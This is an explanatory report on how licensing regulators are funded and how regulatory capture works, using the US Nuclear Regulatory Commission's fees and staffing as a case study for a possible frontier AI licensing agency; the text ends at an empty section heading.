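# Fee-Funded Regulators and the Technical Capacity to License Frontier AI

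## How licensing agencies are paid, and what capture means

A license is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, and it imposes duties on the holder. The English Parliament began requiring licenses for alehouses in 1552 to control disorder, according to *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a Brookings essay by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. Today airlines, power stations, drug manufacturers and banks need licenses.

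In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote that such an agency could require a license before a developer releases a frontier model widely, as governments do with new drugs. It could also require one before the developer builds the model, much as the US requires a special certificate before anyone tests an experimental aircraft. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, and only where other regulation looked inadequate.

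A licensing agency sets a standard, reviews each application against it, inspects the licensee afterward, and eventually renews the license or refuses to. The applicant writes the application and nearly always knows more about its own product than the agency does, so the agency staff's job is to find what the applicant got wrong or left out. People who don't understand a technology will write a standard that measures the wrong thing. A reviewer who can't redo a safety calculation can confirm only that the applicant did one. An inspector has to recognize faults that nobody points out. The agency also has to defend any refusal against the company's own experts, so an agency without experts will usually find it easier to approve.

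### Four ways to pay for the work

The simplest source of funding is general taxation. A legislature passes an appropriation, which permits the agency to spend up to a stated sum, and can cut that sum the next year. The companies don't directly control the money, though they can lobby the legislators who do.

An agency charges a service fee to one applicant or licensee for work on that party's case, often by the hour, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does for licensing and inspection. The agency usually sets the rate in a published rule after public comment, but sometimes the legislature sets it. The agency can enforce payment by withholding approval, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does when it refuses to certify a new vehicle engine until the manufacturer has paid. But the agency can't control how many companies apply. If applications fall sharply, so does its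 income, and it still has to pay most of its staff.

Annual fees and levies spread an agency's costs across a whole industry, including firms that requested nothing that year. Either the legislature or the agency may set the amount. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, bases each bank's charge partly on its assets, and not on the hours examiners spend there. A firm can't refuse to pay and keep operating under the same regulator, but it may be able to switch regulators. A US bank can exchange its national charter for a state one, which gives it a different supervisor and ends its payments to the OCC.

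Under the last arrangement, the company pays a private checker directly, at a price the two negotiate. The law requires the company to hire a checker, such as an auditor, and get its sign-off before proceeding. Unless the law assigns the checker or restricts dismissal, the company can withhold payment by hiring someone else next time. This gives it more direct influence over whoever reviews it than the other three methods do. The agency needs fewer staff, but some must still be able to tell a good checker from a lenient one.

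### Who pays and who authorizes the spending

It is easy to assume that whoever pays an agency controls its budget. In the United States the two often come apart, because an agency needs one legal authority to charge a fee and another to spend the proceeds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared ten fees at six regulators in GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015). The division of control over five of them, as GAO found it then, looked like this:

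| Fee | Who sets the total | Who sets each payer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fee on securities sales | Congress, through the yearly appropriation | Congress, by a method in statute |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tobacco fee | Congress, in statute | Congress, by a formula in statute |
| NRC fees | Congress, as about 90% of the yearly appropriation | The NRC |
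| OCC assessments on banks | The OCC | The OCC |
| EPA fee for pesticide applications | No one: it depends on how many firms apply | Congress, in statute |

A regulator cannot always spend the fees it collects. At the end of fiscal year 2014, the SEC held $6.6 billion in fees that it could not spend, because for years it had collected more than Congress let it use. The EPA's engine fees went into a fund that held $370 million by the same date. Agency officials told GAO that Congress had never appropriated money from that fund for the engine program and had paid for the work out of ordinary appropriations instead. By contrast, the OCC's assessments do not legally count as government funds, and it spends them without asking Congress.

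Some designs fall between those extremes. GAO's *Observations on Agency Spending Authorities* cites the FDA's prescription drug fees, which go to the related program but which Congress must still appropriate. It explains that a yearly vote gives Congress a regular occasion for oversight, which a standing authority to spend removes. Congress can also make fees depend on tax funding. The FDA must refund its drug fees, and the EPA may not charge its pesticide fees, in a year when Congress appropriates less than a set minimum for the agency's work. These minimums make it harder for legislators to let industry money quietly replace public money, though Congress has sometimes waived the EPA's.

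Knowing that an agency is fee-funded is therefore less useful for judging its independence than it seems. One also has to know whether the agency can spend the fees it collects and whether a payer can reduce that income.

### The case for fees

The argument from fairness is that people who benefit from a service should bear its cost. *Federal User Fees*, a 2008 GAO guide, says that when a service gives identifiable users something beyond what the public normally gets, charging them relieves taxpayers and, if the fee is well designed, promotes efficiency. A manufacturer with an engine certificate can sell engines, and a bank gains from customers' confidence that someone is watching banks. But the public also benefits from cleaner air and safer deposits. The payer may not bear the whole cost either, since officials on a panel that GAO convened observed that firms often pass fees on to their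 customers.

The other argument is that fees provide stability. Fees that arrive on a fixed schedule give an agency predictable income, and if it may also keep a reserve, it can retain its staff through a bad year. The US patent office began holding a reserve in 2010 to get through downturns. OCC officials told GAO that their reserve also protects the agency's independence, because it can absorb the lost fees if a bank moves to another regulator. Stable funding matters a good deal for technical staff, who take years to train and will not wait for the next appropriation.

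But fees protect an agency from budget cuts only if it has the authority to spend them. Without that authority, the SEC's $6.6 billion would not have paid for a single examiner. Where agencies do have the authority, the Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* records a concern that fees may bypass regular scrutiny by Congress. Legislators will find it harder to correct an agency if they can't cut its funding.

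### What capture is, and how it happens

Regulatory capture is a lasting shift of an agency's decisions away from the public interest and toward the interests of the industry it regulates. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) adds that the industry must have caused the shift by its own intent and action. Everyday use is looser and covers almost any decision that pleases a company. The book also describes two directions capture can take. In the older theory, firms use regulation to shut out competitors. In what the book calls corrosive capture, firms obtain weaker rules or enforcement. A captured licensing agency might therefore refuse licenses to newcomers who deserve them or grant licenses to incumbents who don't.

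Money is the most familiar route, and its classic account comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. Industries generally acquire their own regulation, argued Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, and it works mainly for their benefit. What they want most is seldom cash, which they would have to share with every new entrant. They want control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. In exchange the industry gives political parties votes and resources, including campaign contributions. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note.)

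His evidence was weaker than his reputation suggests. He tried to predict when American states began to license eleven occupations from each occupation's size and its concentration in cities. Only nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, though all nine had the sign he expected. In his theory the money goes to politicians, so an agency funded entirely by taxes is open to this kind of pressure too. Fees add a separate channel, through the agency's own budget. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak lists dependence on regulated firms for funds among the mechanisms of traditional capture theory.

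Jobs are another route to capture. A regulator who hopes for a better-paid job in the industry has a reason not to offend it, and one who has already moved there knows whom to contact at the agency. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. He adds that these moves change how the regulators who stay see the industry, since a lobbyist they meet may be a former colleague or someone with the kind of job they may later take.

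A third route to capture requires no reward. In a complex field, only the firm may know what a rule would do. McCarty (2017) built a formal model of this situation in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*. In the model, bureaucrats struggle to develop their own expertise, so they depend heavily on the industry and on its willingness to regulate itself. Firms can also overwhelm an agency with detail. US agencies have to consider every submission they receive, and Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term "information capture" for interest groups that exploit this duty by sending more complex material than the staff can process.

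The legal scholar Reiss (2014) objects that the word "capture" condemns a close relationship between regulator and industry before anyone has examined its results. Regulators do need information that industry holds, and a separate body of scholarship encourages the two to collaborate. But the objection is weaker when an agency lacks staff who can check what industry tells it.

The last route is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they count as their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He draws on laboratory and field experiments. In one, officers in training in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to people the experimenters had labeled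 "stars", supposedly for their score on a trivia quiz. His best illustration is from 2010, when staff preparing a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regular regulator, mistaking him for one of the visitors, and the employee answered, "No, I'm one of you."

None of those experiments involved regulators making real decisions, and Kwak doesn't claim to have shown that cultural capture settled any particular policy. In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions have too many causes and nobody has data on whose children go to school together.

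### When a claim of capture holds up

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. They ask anyone who alleges it to state what the public interest was, in terms that could be shown to be wrong, and to give evidence that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. The accuser must also give evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or that some firm gained is not enough.

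Richard Olney's 1892 letter to a railroad president, one of the most quoted documents in the field, fails this test. Olney, a lawyer, advised him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected such a commission to come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but, as Carpenter and Moss point out, it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

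The standard may be too strict. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that the editors admit probably no case satisfies it without controversy. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board only comes close to meeting it. An agency designer can't wait for that kind of proof and doesn't need it, since it is reasonable to guard against a known route of influence before anyone has used it. The test is more useful for judging existing agencies. If a regulator takes fees from industry and then approves most applications, it has a motive worth investigating, but those facts alone don't show capture.

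Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that some weak capture is nearly everywhere, in which case the practical task is to limit it.

### Why frontier AI makes the problem sharp

Very few companies build frontier models, so an agency funded by their fees would have high payer concentration, with a handful of payers supplying most of its income. If five developers shared a levy equally, losing one would cut the budget by a fifth but the work by much less. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries can also put more resources into political campaigns, so funding the agency from taxes would not fully remove their influence. The technology changes within months, faster than most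 agencies can write a rule or fill a post, and the people who understand it best can earn far more at the developers than in government. Much of what a reviewer would need to know about how a company trained a model and what its staff saw in testing exists only inside the company. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that regulators with too little expertise risk capture through this gap in information. They suggested remedies including independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, rotation of staff between roles, and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw. Each of these still requires an agency that can hire people able to question a developer's account of its own model, and pay them with money the developer can't take away.

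## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges its licensees

The NRC licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States, along with fuel factories, hospitals and other users of radioactive material. In fiscal year 2026, it had to collect about 84% of its budget from these licensees and from companies applying for licenses. Congress has changed the fee requirement several times since 1986, so the NRC's history provides long-running evidence of how having to recover costs affects a technical regulator.

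### From flat fees to nearly full recovery

The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 allowed federal agencies to charge for a specific benefit to a particular party, such as the review of a license application. *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation* (Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra, 2021) traces how the nuclear regulator used the act. It was written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactor designs and wants applicants to pay less. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued its first fee schedule in 1968, with flat charges that rose with the size of the plant. A large reactor paid about $314,000 in 2020 dollars for its construction permit and operating license together, a fraction of what the regulatory work cost. The commission also charged plants that already had licenses, but it had to refund the money because the charges went beyond any specific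 benefit to those plants.

Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Taxpayers paid for most of the new NRC until the mid-1980s, when Congress was looking for ways to narrow the deficit. In 1986, Congress required the NRC to recover up to a third of its total budget through fees. Much of that budget went to research and rule-writing, which serve no single licensee, so the NRC also began charging an annual fee for every operating reactor. Utilities sued, but in 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the fee, ruling that the NRC didn't have to show a specific benefit to each payer.

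The required share rose quickly after that, and later fell:

| Law passed | What the NRC had to recover through fees |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Up to 33% of its budget |
| 1987 | At least 45%, for fiscal 1988 and 1989 |
| 1990 | About 100%, from fiscal 1991 |
| 2000 | Two percentage points less each year from fiscal 2001, reaching 90% in 2005 |
| 2005 | 90% permanently, from fiscal 2007 |
| 2018 | About 100% of what remains after a list of excluded activities |
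| 2024 | The same, with a longer list |

Under the 45% rule, the NRC had to collect at least $177 million toward its $392.8 million budget for fiscal 1988, and it collected $178.5 million, according to *Affirmation/Discussion and Vote* (NRC, 1988), the file on the commission's approval of new fees. The 1990 law first covered five years, and Congress extended it in 1993, according to a later NRC fee rule (1995). The law excluded from the calculation the money the agency received from a separate federal fund for nuclear waste.

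In 1990, before full recovery passed, the chair and ranking member of the Senate committee that oversees the NRC opposed it as "impractical and inequitable." They argued that the agency could not reasonably relate such large fees to its services, and that other agencies' regulated industries bore no such burden. Ten years later Congress accepted part of the objection and lowered the share. The NRC (2006) attributed the change to concerns about making licensees pay for work that brought them no direct benefit. The agency's international programs are an example.

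Under the 90% rule, tax money could make up only a tenth of the NRC's budget. A Senate committee noted in 2016 that if legislators added $1 million of tax money to prepare for new kinds of reactor, the NRC would have to bill licensees another $9 million to keep that ratio. Congress removed this problem in 2018 with the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which replaced the fixed percentage with a list of activities that taxpayers fund. Starting in October 2025, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 added to the list work on nuclear exports and part of the cost of reviewing advanced reactors, which are newer designs that are often smaller than today's plants or use a coolant other than ordinary water.

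### The fiscal 2026 budget

For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the NRC a budget of $971.5 million. In its final fee rule for the year, the NRC (2026) excluded $152.6 million from the amount it must recover through fees. About half of the excluded money, $76.4 million, went to what the agency calls fee relief, which includes exemptions for nonprofit universities, discounts for small businesses and support for states that regulate radioactive materials themselves. Another $20.6 million was for export and other international work, $19.4 million for overhead on advanced-reactor reviews, $19.2 million for developing the rules and methods for those reviews, and $14.4 million for homeland security.

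That left about $819 million to collect. By law the NRC must first charge service fees to anyone who receives an identifiable service, and it expected these to bring in $188.2 million. Annual fees had to supply the other $630.6 million. Because annual fees cover the remainder, they rise whenever the agency expects to collect less in hourly service fees.

The statute calls for recovering "approximately 100 percent", but the exclusions have brought the real figure down to 84% of the budget, below the 90% that Congress abandoned as too rigid. Annual fees have also grown as a share of fee income, from 68% in the fiscal 2020 proposal to 77% in 2026. For fiscal 2020, the NRC proposed to raise $230.6 million from service fees and $497.9 million from annual fees, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Industry Group Lauds Increased Transparency in NRC Fee Explanation* (2020).

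The operators of power reactors pay most of the NRC's fees. The NRC assigned $682.4 million of its 2026 budget to operating reactors and applicants for new ones, subtracted the $158.6 million it expected to bill that group in service fees, and made some small adjustments. It divided the remaining $527.6 million equally among 95 reactors, or $5,554,000 each. It also charged each reactor $325,000 toward regulating spent fuel and closed plants, for a total of $5,879,000. The fee is the same for large and medium-sized reactors, but the NRC has a sliding scale for small modular reactors, none of which yet operates in the United States.

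### What an hour of review costs

To set its hourly rate, the NRC adds up the salaries of the staff who do the agency's core work and the cost of everyone and everything that supports them, then divides by the number of hours the core staff can be expected to spend on that work:

hourly rate = (core salaries + program support + agency support) ÷ (core staff × productive hours per person)

The advanced-reactor rate, which Congress created in the ADVANCE Act, uses only the salaries and staff of the reactor safety program and leaves out both kinds of support. The inputs for 2026 were:

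| | Full rate | Advanced-reactor rate |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits of core staff | $361.3 million | $282.8 million |
| Program support (supervisors, assistants, travel) | $115.3 million | left out |
| Agency support (offices, computing, finance, inspector general) | $312.3 million | left out |
| Core staff, in full-time equivalents | 1,582.1 | 1,236.6 |
| Productive hours per person | 1,481 | 1,481 |
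| Total hours | 2,343,090 | 1,831,405 |
| Rate per hour | $337 | $154 |

The figure of 1,481 hours comes from staff time records for fiscal 2022 to 2024. The NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* show that about 2.1 million of the 3 million hours recorded went to core work, and the rest went to training, administration and leave. Applying that proportion to a standard federal work year of 2,087 hours gives 1,481. The NRC bills contractors' work on top of either rate.

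About $154 of the $337 pays the person doing the review. Roughly $49 goes to supervisors and other program support, and $133 to running the agency. Leaving out program support and agency costs therefore cuts the price by more than half.

It also explains why the full rate rose from $318 to $337 in a year when the costs behind it fell by 3.3%. The agency lost staff, mostly to resignations, and its total productive hours fell by almost 9%, while spending on agency support barely changed. When one commenter asked why support spending had not fallen, the NRC replied that it still had to maintain its buildings, computers and security.

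A review that takes 10,000 staff hours costs the applicant $3.37 million at the full rate and $1.54 million at the advanced-reactor rate. Taxpayers cover the $1.83 million difference because Congress put the omitted support costs on the list of excluded activities. When one commenter worried that existing plants would pay the difference through their annual fees, the NRC pointed to that exclusion. The $19.4 million set aside for this in 2026 would cover the discount on roughly 106,000 hours, or between ten and eleven reviews of this size. Companies still preparing an application also get the lower rate for work agreed in a licensing plan, but only until September 2030.

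### Caps on service fees

Until recently, an applicant owed the full cost of its review. The NRC sometimes gave an estimate, but the estimate didn't limit the bill. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump told the agency to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them with fixed caps on service fees. The caps took effect on October 1, 2026, and the NRC left the deadlines to a later rule. In a press release, the NRC (2026) presented the caps as a way to give companies certainty about costs and to lower barriers to new projects.

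Each type of application has its own fee cap. For a combined license, which lets a company build and operate a reactor, the cap is $30.1 million if the company has no earlier approval to rely on, or $14.6 million at the advanced-reactor rate. The cap for renewing a reactor's license is $5.4 million. The NRC must set a lower cap for a particular application where it can, for instance when the applicant relies on a design the agency has already approved.

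The cap covers only the period from the NRC's acceptance of a complete application to its final decision. Talks and reviews before acceptance are uncapped and can last for years. Gilbert and colleagues report that NuScale, the first company to get an advanced design certified, spent about three and a half years in formal review but more than ten years in the whole process.

The agency may raise a cap only for "applicant failure", which means a problem that was within a diligent applicant's reasonable control, that the NRC did not cause, and that leads to substantial delay or requires significantly more work. If a review goes over its cap for any other reason, the NRC has promised to finish it without charging the excess to the applicant or other licensees. The agency has not said outright who will pay, but it points to its power to exclude activities from fee recovery, which means general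 taxation. Excluding a cost only changes who reimburses the Treasury and doesn't give the NRC any more to spend, so the extra staff hours would have to be taken from other work in the same budget.

Some commenters warned that staff would become reluctant to work on anything likely to exceed a fee cap, and that applicants would have a reason to delay. The NRC disagreed, and expects caps to encourage staff to identify important safety issues early and applicants to cooperate. Neither side had evidence, since no review had yet taken place under a cap. The commenters' worry seems reasonable for a hard review that is close to its cap. Under hourly billing, the applicant pays for the time a reviewer spends on another question, but once a review exceeds its cap, the agency pays and a manager has to explain the overrun.

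The NRC had fee ceilings once before and abolished them. In the 1980s, it charged companies at most $20,000 to review a topical report, a document on a safety question that later applications can cite. Staff finished 31 of these reviews in 1987, at costs from about $200 to $146,500, according to the NRC. Twelve cost more than the ceiling, and the agency could not recover about $550,000. Companies argued that unlimited fees would discourage them from submitting reports at all. The NRC removed the ceilings anyway, on the principle that those who need the most staff work should pay the most. The 2026 caps make fees more predictable for applicants again but partly depart from that principle.

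### Whether licensees can use money as leverage

The NRC is fairly safe from capture through a licensee's threat to stop paying. Its fees go to the Treasury, and Congress votes the agency's budget each year. A utility that withheld its fee over an inspection would owe the government a debt, and the inspectors' pay would not change. The NRC also doesn't lose money by refusing a license, because the next year's annual fees can make up for a shortfall in service fees.

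Licensees can still seek lower fees through Congress. When legislators cut a dollar from the recoverable part of the NRC's budget, licensees save that dollar and taxpayers save nothing. The companies the NRC inspects therefore have a stronger financial reason than anyone else to want a smaller agency. Their interest is also concentrated, since the annual fees on 95 reactors supply 64% of the agency's fee income.

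There are mild signs of this pressure. The NRC received ten submissions on its 2026 fee proposal, including several objections to the overall size of the budget and several requests to use unspent money from earlier years to reduce annual fees. The agency replied that it needed direction from Congress to use the money this way. Gilbert and colleagues found that in each of the five years to 2020, Congress gave the NRC between $32 million and $69 million less than the administration had requested, and over the decade the budget shrank by almost 30%.

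None of this meets the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set for regulatory capture. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to plant closures and fewer applications, and an agency with less to review can reasonably cost less.

Licensees have also objected to particular spending, and in one early case they lost. Seven utilities with reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox had agreed to share the cost of a test facility with the NRC. In 1988 they complained that the agency was about to recover its own share from them through annual fees. The NRC staff kept the $2.7 million charge, reasoning that an exemption would shift the burden to other licensees. This was one small dispute, so it proves little about whether the agency generally resists pressure from the companies that pay its fees.

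### What happens when reactors close

Because reactors split the annual fee equally, each closure raises the bill for the rest. Inspectors stop visiting a closed plant, but research and rule-writing for the remaining plants cost about as much as before. If five of the 95 reactors had closed and nothing else had changed, the 2026 fee would have been about $5.86 million per reactor instead of $5.55 million. A closed plant with spent fuel on its site still pays, but only the $325,000 charge. Adding a reactor lowers the bill for the others. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status in late fiscal 2025, and without it each of the other 94 reactors would have owed about $59,000 more.

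Congress tried to limit this effect in 2018. The current text of the law, the *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act* (2024), lists among its purposes a fee structure that does not unfairly burden existing licensees when reactors close early or workload forecasts are wrong. It limits the annual fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which was $6.537 million in 2026. If the NRC had to recover the same total as in 2026, fifteen reactors would have to close to push the fee past that limit. The NRC would then have to spend less or persuade Congress to provide more tax money.

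This gives the agency a long-run interest in the industry's survival. Greenpeace has made a similar criticism in South Africa, arguing that license fees give the nuclear regulator a stake in the expansion of nuclear power. Gilbert and colleagues, who cite the criticism, answer that other countries regard the NRC as the prime example of an independent safety regulator despite its fees. But they want new reactors built, and a good reputation is weak evidence of how the NRC decides close cases. The industry's collapse is a distant threat to the NRC while 95 reactors pay fees and others prepare to restart, but an agency with five payers would face that threat much sooner.

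### Billed hours and unbilled work

Hourly billing gives the NRC less reason to work slowly than one might expect, because the agency's budget does not grow with the hours it bills. An extra million dollars in service fees lowers the total annual fees by a million. But the NRC isn't rewarded for working faster either. In 2026 it expected to bill $17 million less in service fees than the year before, partly because it had cut the time needed to renew reactor licenses, and it listed this drop among the reasons the annual fee for reactors went up. The company with the quicker renewal saved money, but until Congress reduces the budget, all reactor owners make up the difference through their annual fees.

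Hourly billing also left applicants with the financial risk of a slow review. Gilbert and colleagues put NuScale's fees at about $70 million, equal to at least 14 years of annual fees for an operating reactor. The company says certification cost it more than half a billion dollars, including its own engineering and development. For years, companies also had difficulty checking their bills. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017) describes the fee calculations as complex and so poorly explained that companies struggled to comment on them. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2018) reported that the NRC's inspector general and staff had found several problems in its billing. By 2020 the NRC had introduced electronic billing and explained its fees better, though GAO still wanted clearer cost information for licensees.

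The NRC has more difficulty funding work that nobody has asked for yet. Before an application arrives, it has no applicant to bill for learning about a new technology. It can put the cost into annual fees, but then the owners of existing plants pay to prepare for someone else's reactor. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, wrote in 2017 that those licensees "may not all be supportive" of such spending. The Senate committee said in 2016 that the NRC devoted few resources to advanced reactors because it would be unfair to charge current licensees and their electricity customers for exploratory work. As early as 2008, another commissioner, Peter Lyons, told senators that the agency had limited its preparations because no US licensee was seriously interested in building the small reactors then under discussion.

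Under the NRC's fee system, the first applicant with a new reactor design pays for the staff to learn how to review it. Most of the NRC's rules assume large water-cooled reactors, so the staff and the applicant have to work out which requirements apply to each new design. Later applicants benefit from this work without paying for it. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that taxpayers should bear much more of the cost of reviewing new designs, since the public gains from safe reactors and cleaner air. They note that the Federal Aviation Administration does not charge for reviewing aircraft designs. They add that, as of April 2021, no reactor licensed under the 1990 fee system had started operating. This last argument is weaker, because they concede that the main reason was economic, and two such reactors have since started up in Georgia.

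Their case for public money is strongest for preparation, and Congress has partly agreed. It gave the NRC $4.6 million outside the fee system for advanced-reactor rules and methods in fiscal 2018 and $15.5 million in 2020. The amount reached $23.8 million in 2025 and fell to $19.2 million in 2026, about 2% of the agency's budget. This money pays for general groundwork, not work on particular applications. The NRC still has very little money to hire and train reviewers before a wave of applications arrives.

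## Nuclear Regulatory Commission staffing when applications surge

An entry-level recruit at the NRC trains for 18 months. A company can decide to apply for a reactor license, or drop the idea, in much less time, so the agency has to hire reviewers before it knows how many applications will come. This has caused problems three times since the mid-2000s. First, most of the expected applications did not come, then applications came for unfamiliar kinds of reactor, and most recently applications increased while staff were leaving.

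### The applications of the 2000s

In January 2007, the NRC expected at least 20 applications for 29 new reactors, beginning that October. GAO's *Human Capital* (2007) reported that the agency needed to grow to handle them, while about a third of its staff with critical skills would become eligible to retire by 2010. The NRC hired for the expected workload, but the applications led to little beyond the two new reactors in Georgia.

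The NRC then shrank. The Fukushima accident of 2011 helped reduce its workload, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2017), and the agency forecast that workload only for the two-year budget cycle. It issued its first strategic workforce plan in 2016. A year later, GAO recommended that it set goals for the size and makeup of its workforce and track employees' skills systematically. GAO warned that the NRC might otherwise not know how many people it needed, or which ones.

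Training a recruit takes almost two years, so if managers wait to hire until an application appears in the forecast, the new staff may not be ready until the review is well under way. If managers hire earlier and the application never arrives, the operators of existing reactors pay the salaries through their annual fees.

The NRC has since tried to forecast better. In the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2025), staff described planning software that rates how likely each expected project is to go ahead. Such ratings might have moderated hiring in the 2000s, but managers would still have to guess whether to staff for an application with even odds.

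### Reactors without water cooling

From about 2019, companies brought the NRC designs for reactors cooled by gas, liquid sodium or molten salt, while the staff had worked mostly on water-cooled reactors. The coolant changes which accidents matter. For most water-cooled plants, reviewers spend a lot of effort on what happens if a pipe breaks and the pressurized water escapes. Sodium and molten salt run at low pressure, so that accident is less of a concern, but sodium burns in air and salt can corrode the metal around it.

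Few NRC reviewers had handled anything comparable when the agency gave TerraPower a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in early 2026. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse noted in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that it was the first commercial permit in over 40 years for a reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

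GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) examined how the NRC had changed its licensing process for advanced reactors and how well those changes had prepared it. The auditors read the agency's documents and interviewed its officials and 17 outside stakeholders, whose views they did not treat as representative. They credited the NRC with reorganizing its licensing offices, setting up dedicated review teams and publishing a guide for developers. These steps had helped but had not fully solved the agency's difficulty in hiring and keeping the people it needed. The NRC was already paying recruitment, relocation and retention incentives, but it had no benchmarks to show whether they worked.

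GAO made four recommendations, and the NRC generally agreed with them:

| GAO's recommendation in 2023 | What the NRC has done |
|---|---|
| Write procedures for scheduling the review of an incomplete application | Declined in April 2026, because it considers accepting such an application unlikely |
| Finish guidance on how far developers should engage with it before applying | Issued the guidance in March 2024 |
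| Set benchmarks and measures for recruitment and retention incentives | Began a pilot and expected to finish by September 2026 |
| Explain when developers should meet the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts | Issued the guidance in April 2025 |

Both completed recommendations concern guidance for developers. The recommendation about the NRC's own staffing has taken much longer, and GAO now lists advanced-reactor licensing as one of three areas at the agency that need urgent attention. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the NRC had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations GAO identified in May 2025.

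The NRC's inspector general found attrition at or below the federal rate of 7 to 9 percent and judged the agency's efforts to retain staff effective, but found its recruitment data incomplete and unreliable (NRC OIG, 2024). Hiring was also slow, taking an average of 159 days in 2023 and 137 days in 2024, against a government target of 80.

### Departures and hiring in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, the NRC had 22 active or planned applications for advanced reactors, and its chair, David Wright, thought as many as 15 more could come soon. Camacho (2025) reported in *Nuclear regulators signal shift to vigorous licensing* that Wright also said he would let attrition shrink the workforce. He wanted to see who left, fill gaps from inside the agency where possible, and then identify the gaps that remained.

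The NRC lost far more employees than usual between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59. The figures come from the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), held the week before, and cover permanent staff outside the inspector general's office. About two-thirds of those who left retired. The 510 include 112 people who took the government's deferred resignation offer.

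In June 2025, the NRC projected that 291 departures would mean an attrition rate of 10.8% for the fiscal year, which implies a workforce of about 2,700. Losing 510 people means losing almost a fifth of that workforce. Senator Angela Alsobrooks put the expected rate for fiscal 2026 at 14 to 15%, compared with a historical average of about 8%.

Many of the staff who left the NRC had decades of service, and a wave of senior leaders retired or went to industry. Jennifer Golder, who runs the agency's personnel office, said the departures had created "a knowledge vacuum" and put great pressure on the supervisors who remained. The agency gave those supervisors toolkits for quickly collecting what departing colleagues knew.

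For most of 2025, the NRC could replace very few of these people because of a government hiring freeze. Each exception needed approval from the agency's top official or the commission, and the post had to be on a list approved by the federal personnel office. By early June 2025, the NRC had advertised three vacancies. The personnel office lifted the freeze for the NRC in January 2026.

The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) for April to June, combined with the NRC's edition for the previous quarter, gives these totals for fiscal 2026:

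| Quarter | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 7 | 116 |
| January to March 2026 | 10 | 173 |
| April to June 2026 | 55 | 68 |

Hiring seems to have nearly caught up by the summer, but the totals include temporary employees, and the roughly 50 student interns who started that spring may account for much of the improvement. The agency had another 56 permanent recruits and returning employees due to start as of late April, and its average hiring time for outside candidates had fallen to 53 days.

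The ADVANCE Act let the NRC hire directly, pay more flexibly and award bonuses. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people over two years but had not used the other two powers. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganization and use the new planning tool to take an inventory of the workforce. They had postponed that tool several times, most recently to the last quarter of 2026. As of July, the NRC also had no measures for judging whether the new powers helped, though GAO had asked for something similar in 2023.

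The NRC did not appear to have run out of money to pay reviewers. By the end of June 2026, three-quarters of the way through the fiscal year, it had committed 68% of its fee-based funds and spent 54%. A government shutdown in the fall probably explains some of the lag.

A surge in applications also makes it harder to keep reviewers, because the companies preparing the applications want to hire them. Whitehouse told the commissioners at the Senate hearing that nuclear engineers had few other places to go when the industry was nearly dead, but now have offers from companies that "can pay real money". The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, agreed that private employers were one reason people left, and said departing staff had also mentioned long commutes and wanting to telework full-time.

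### How expertise enters a review

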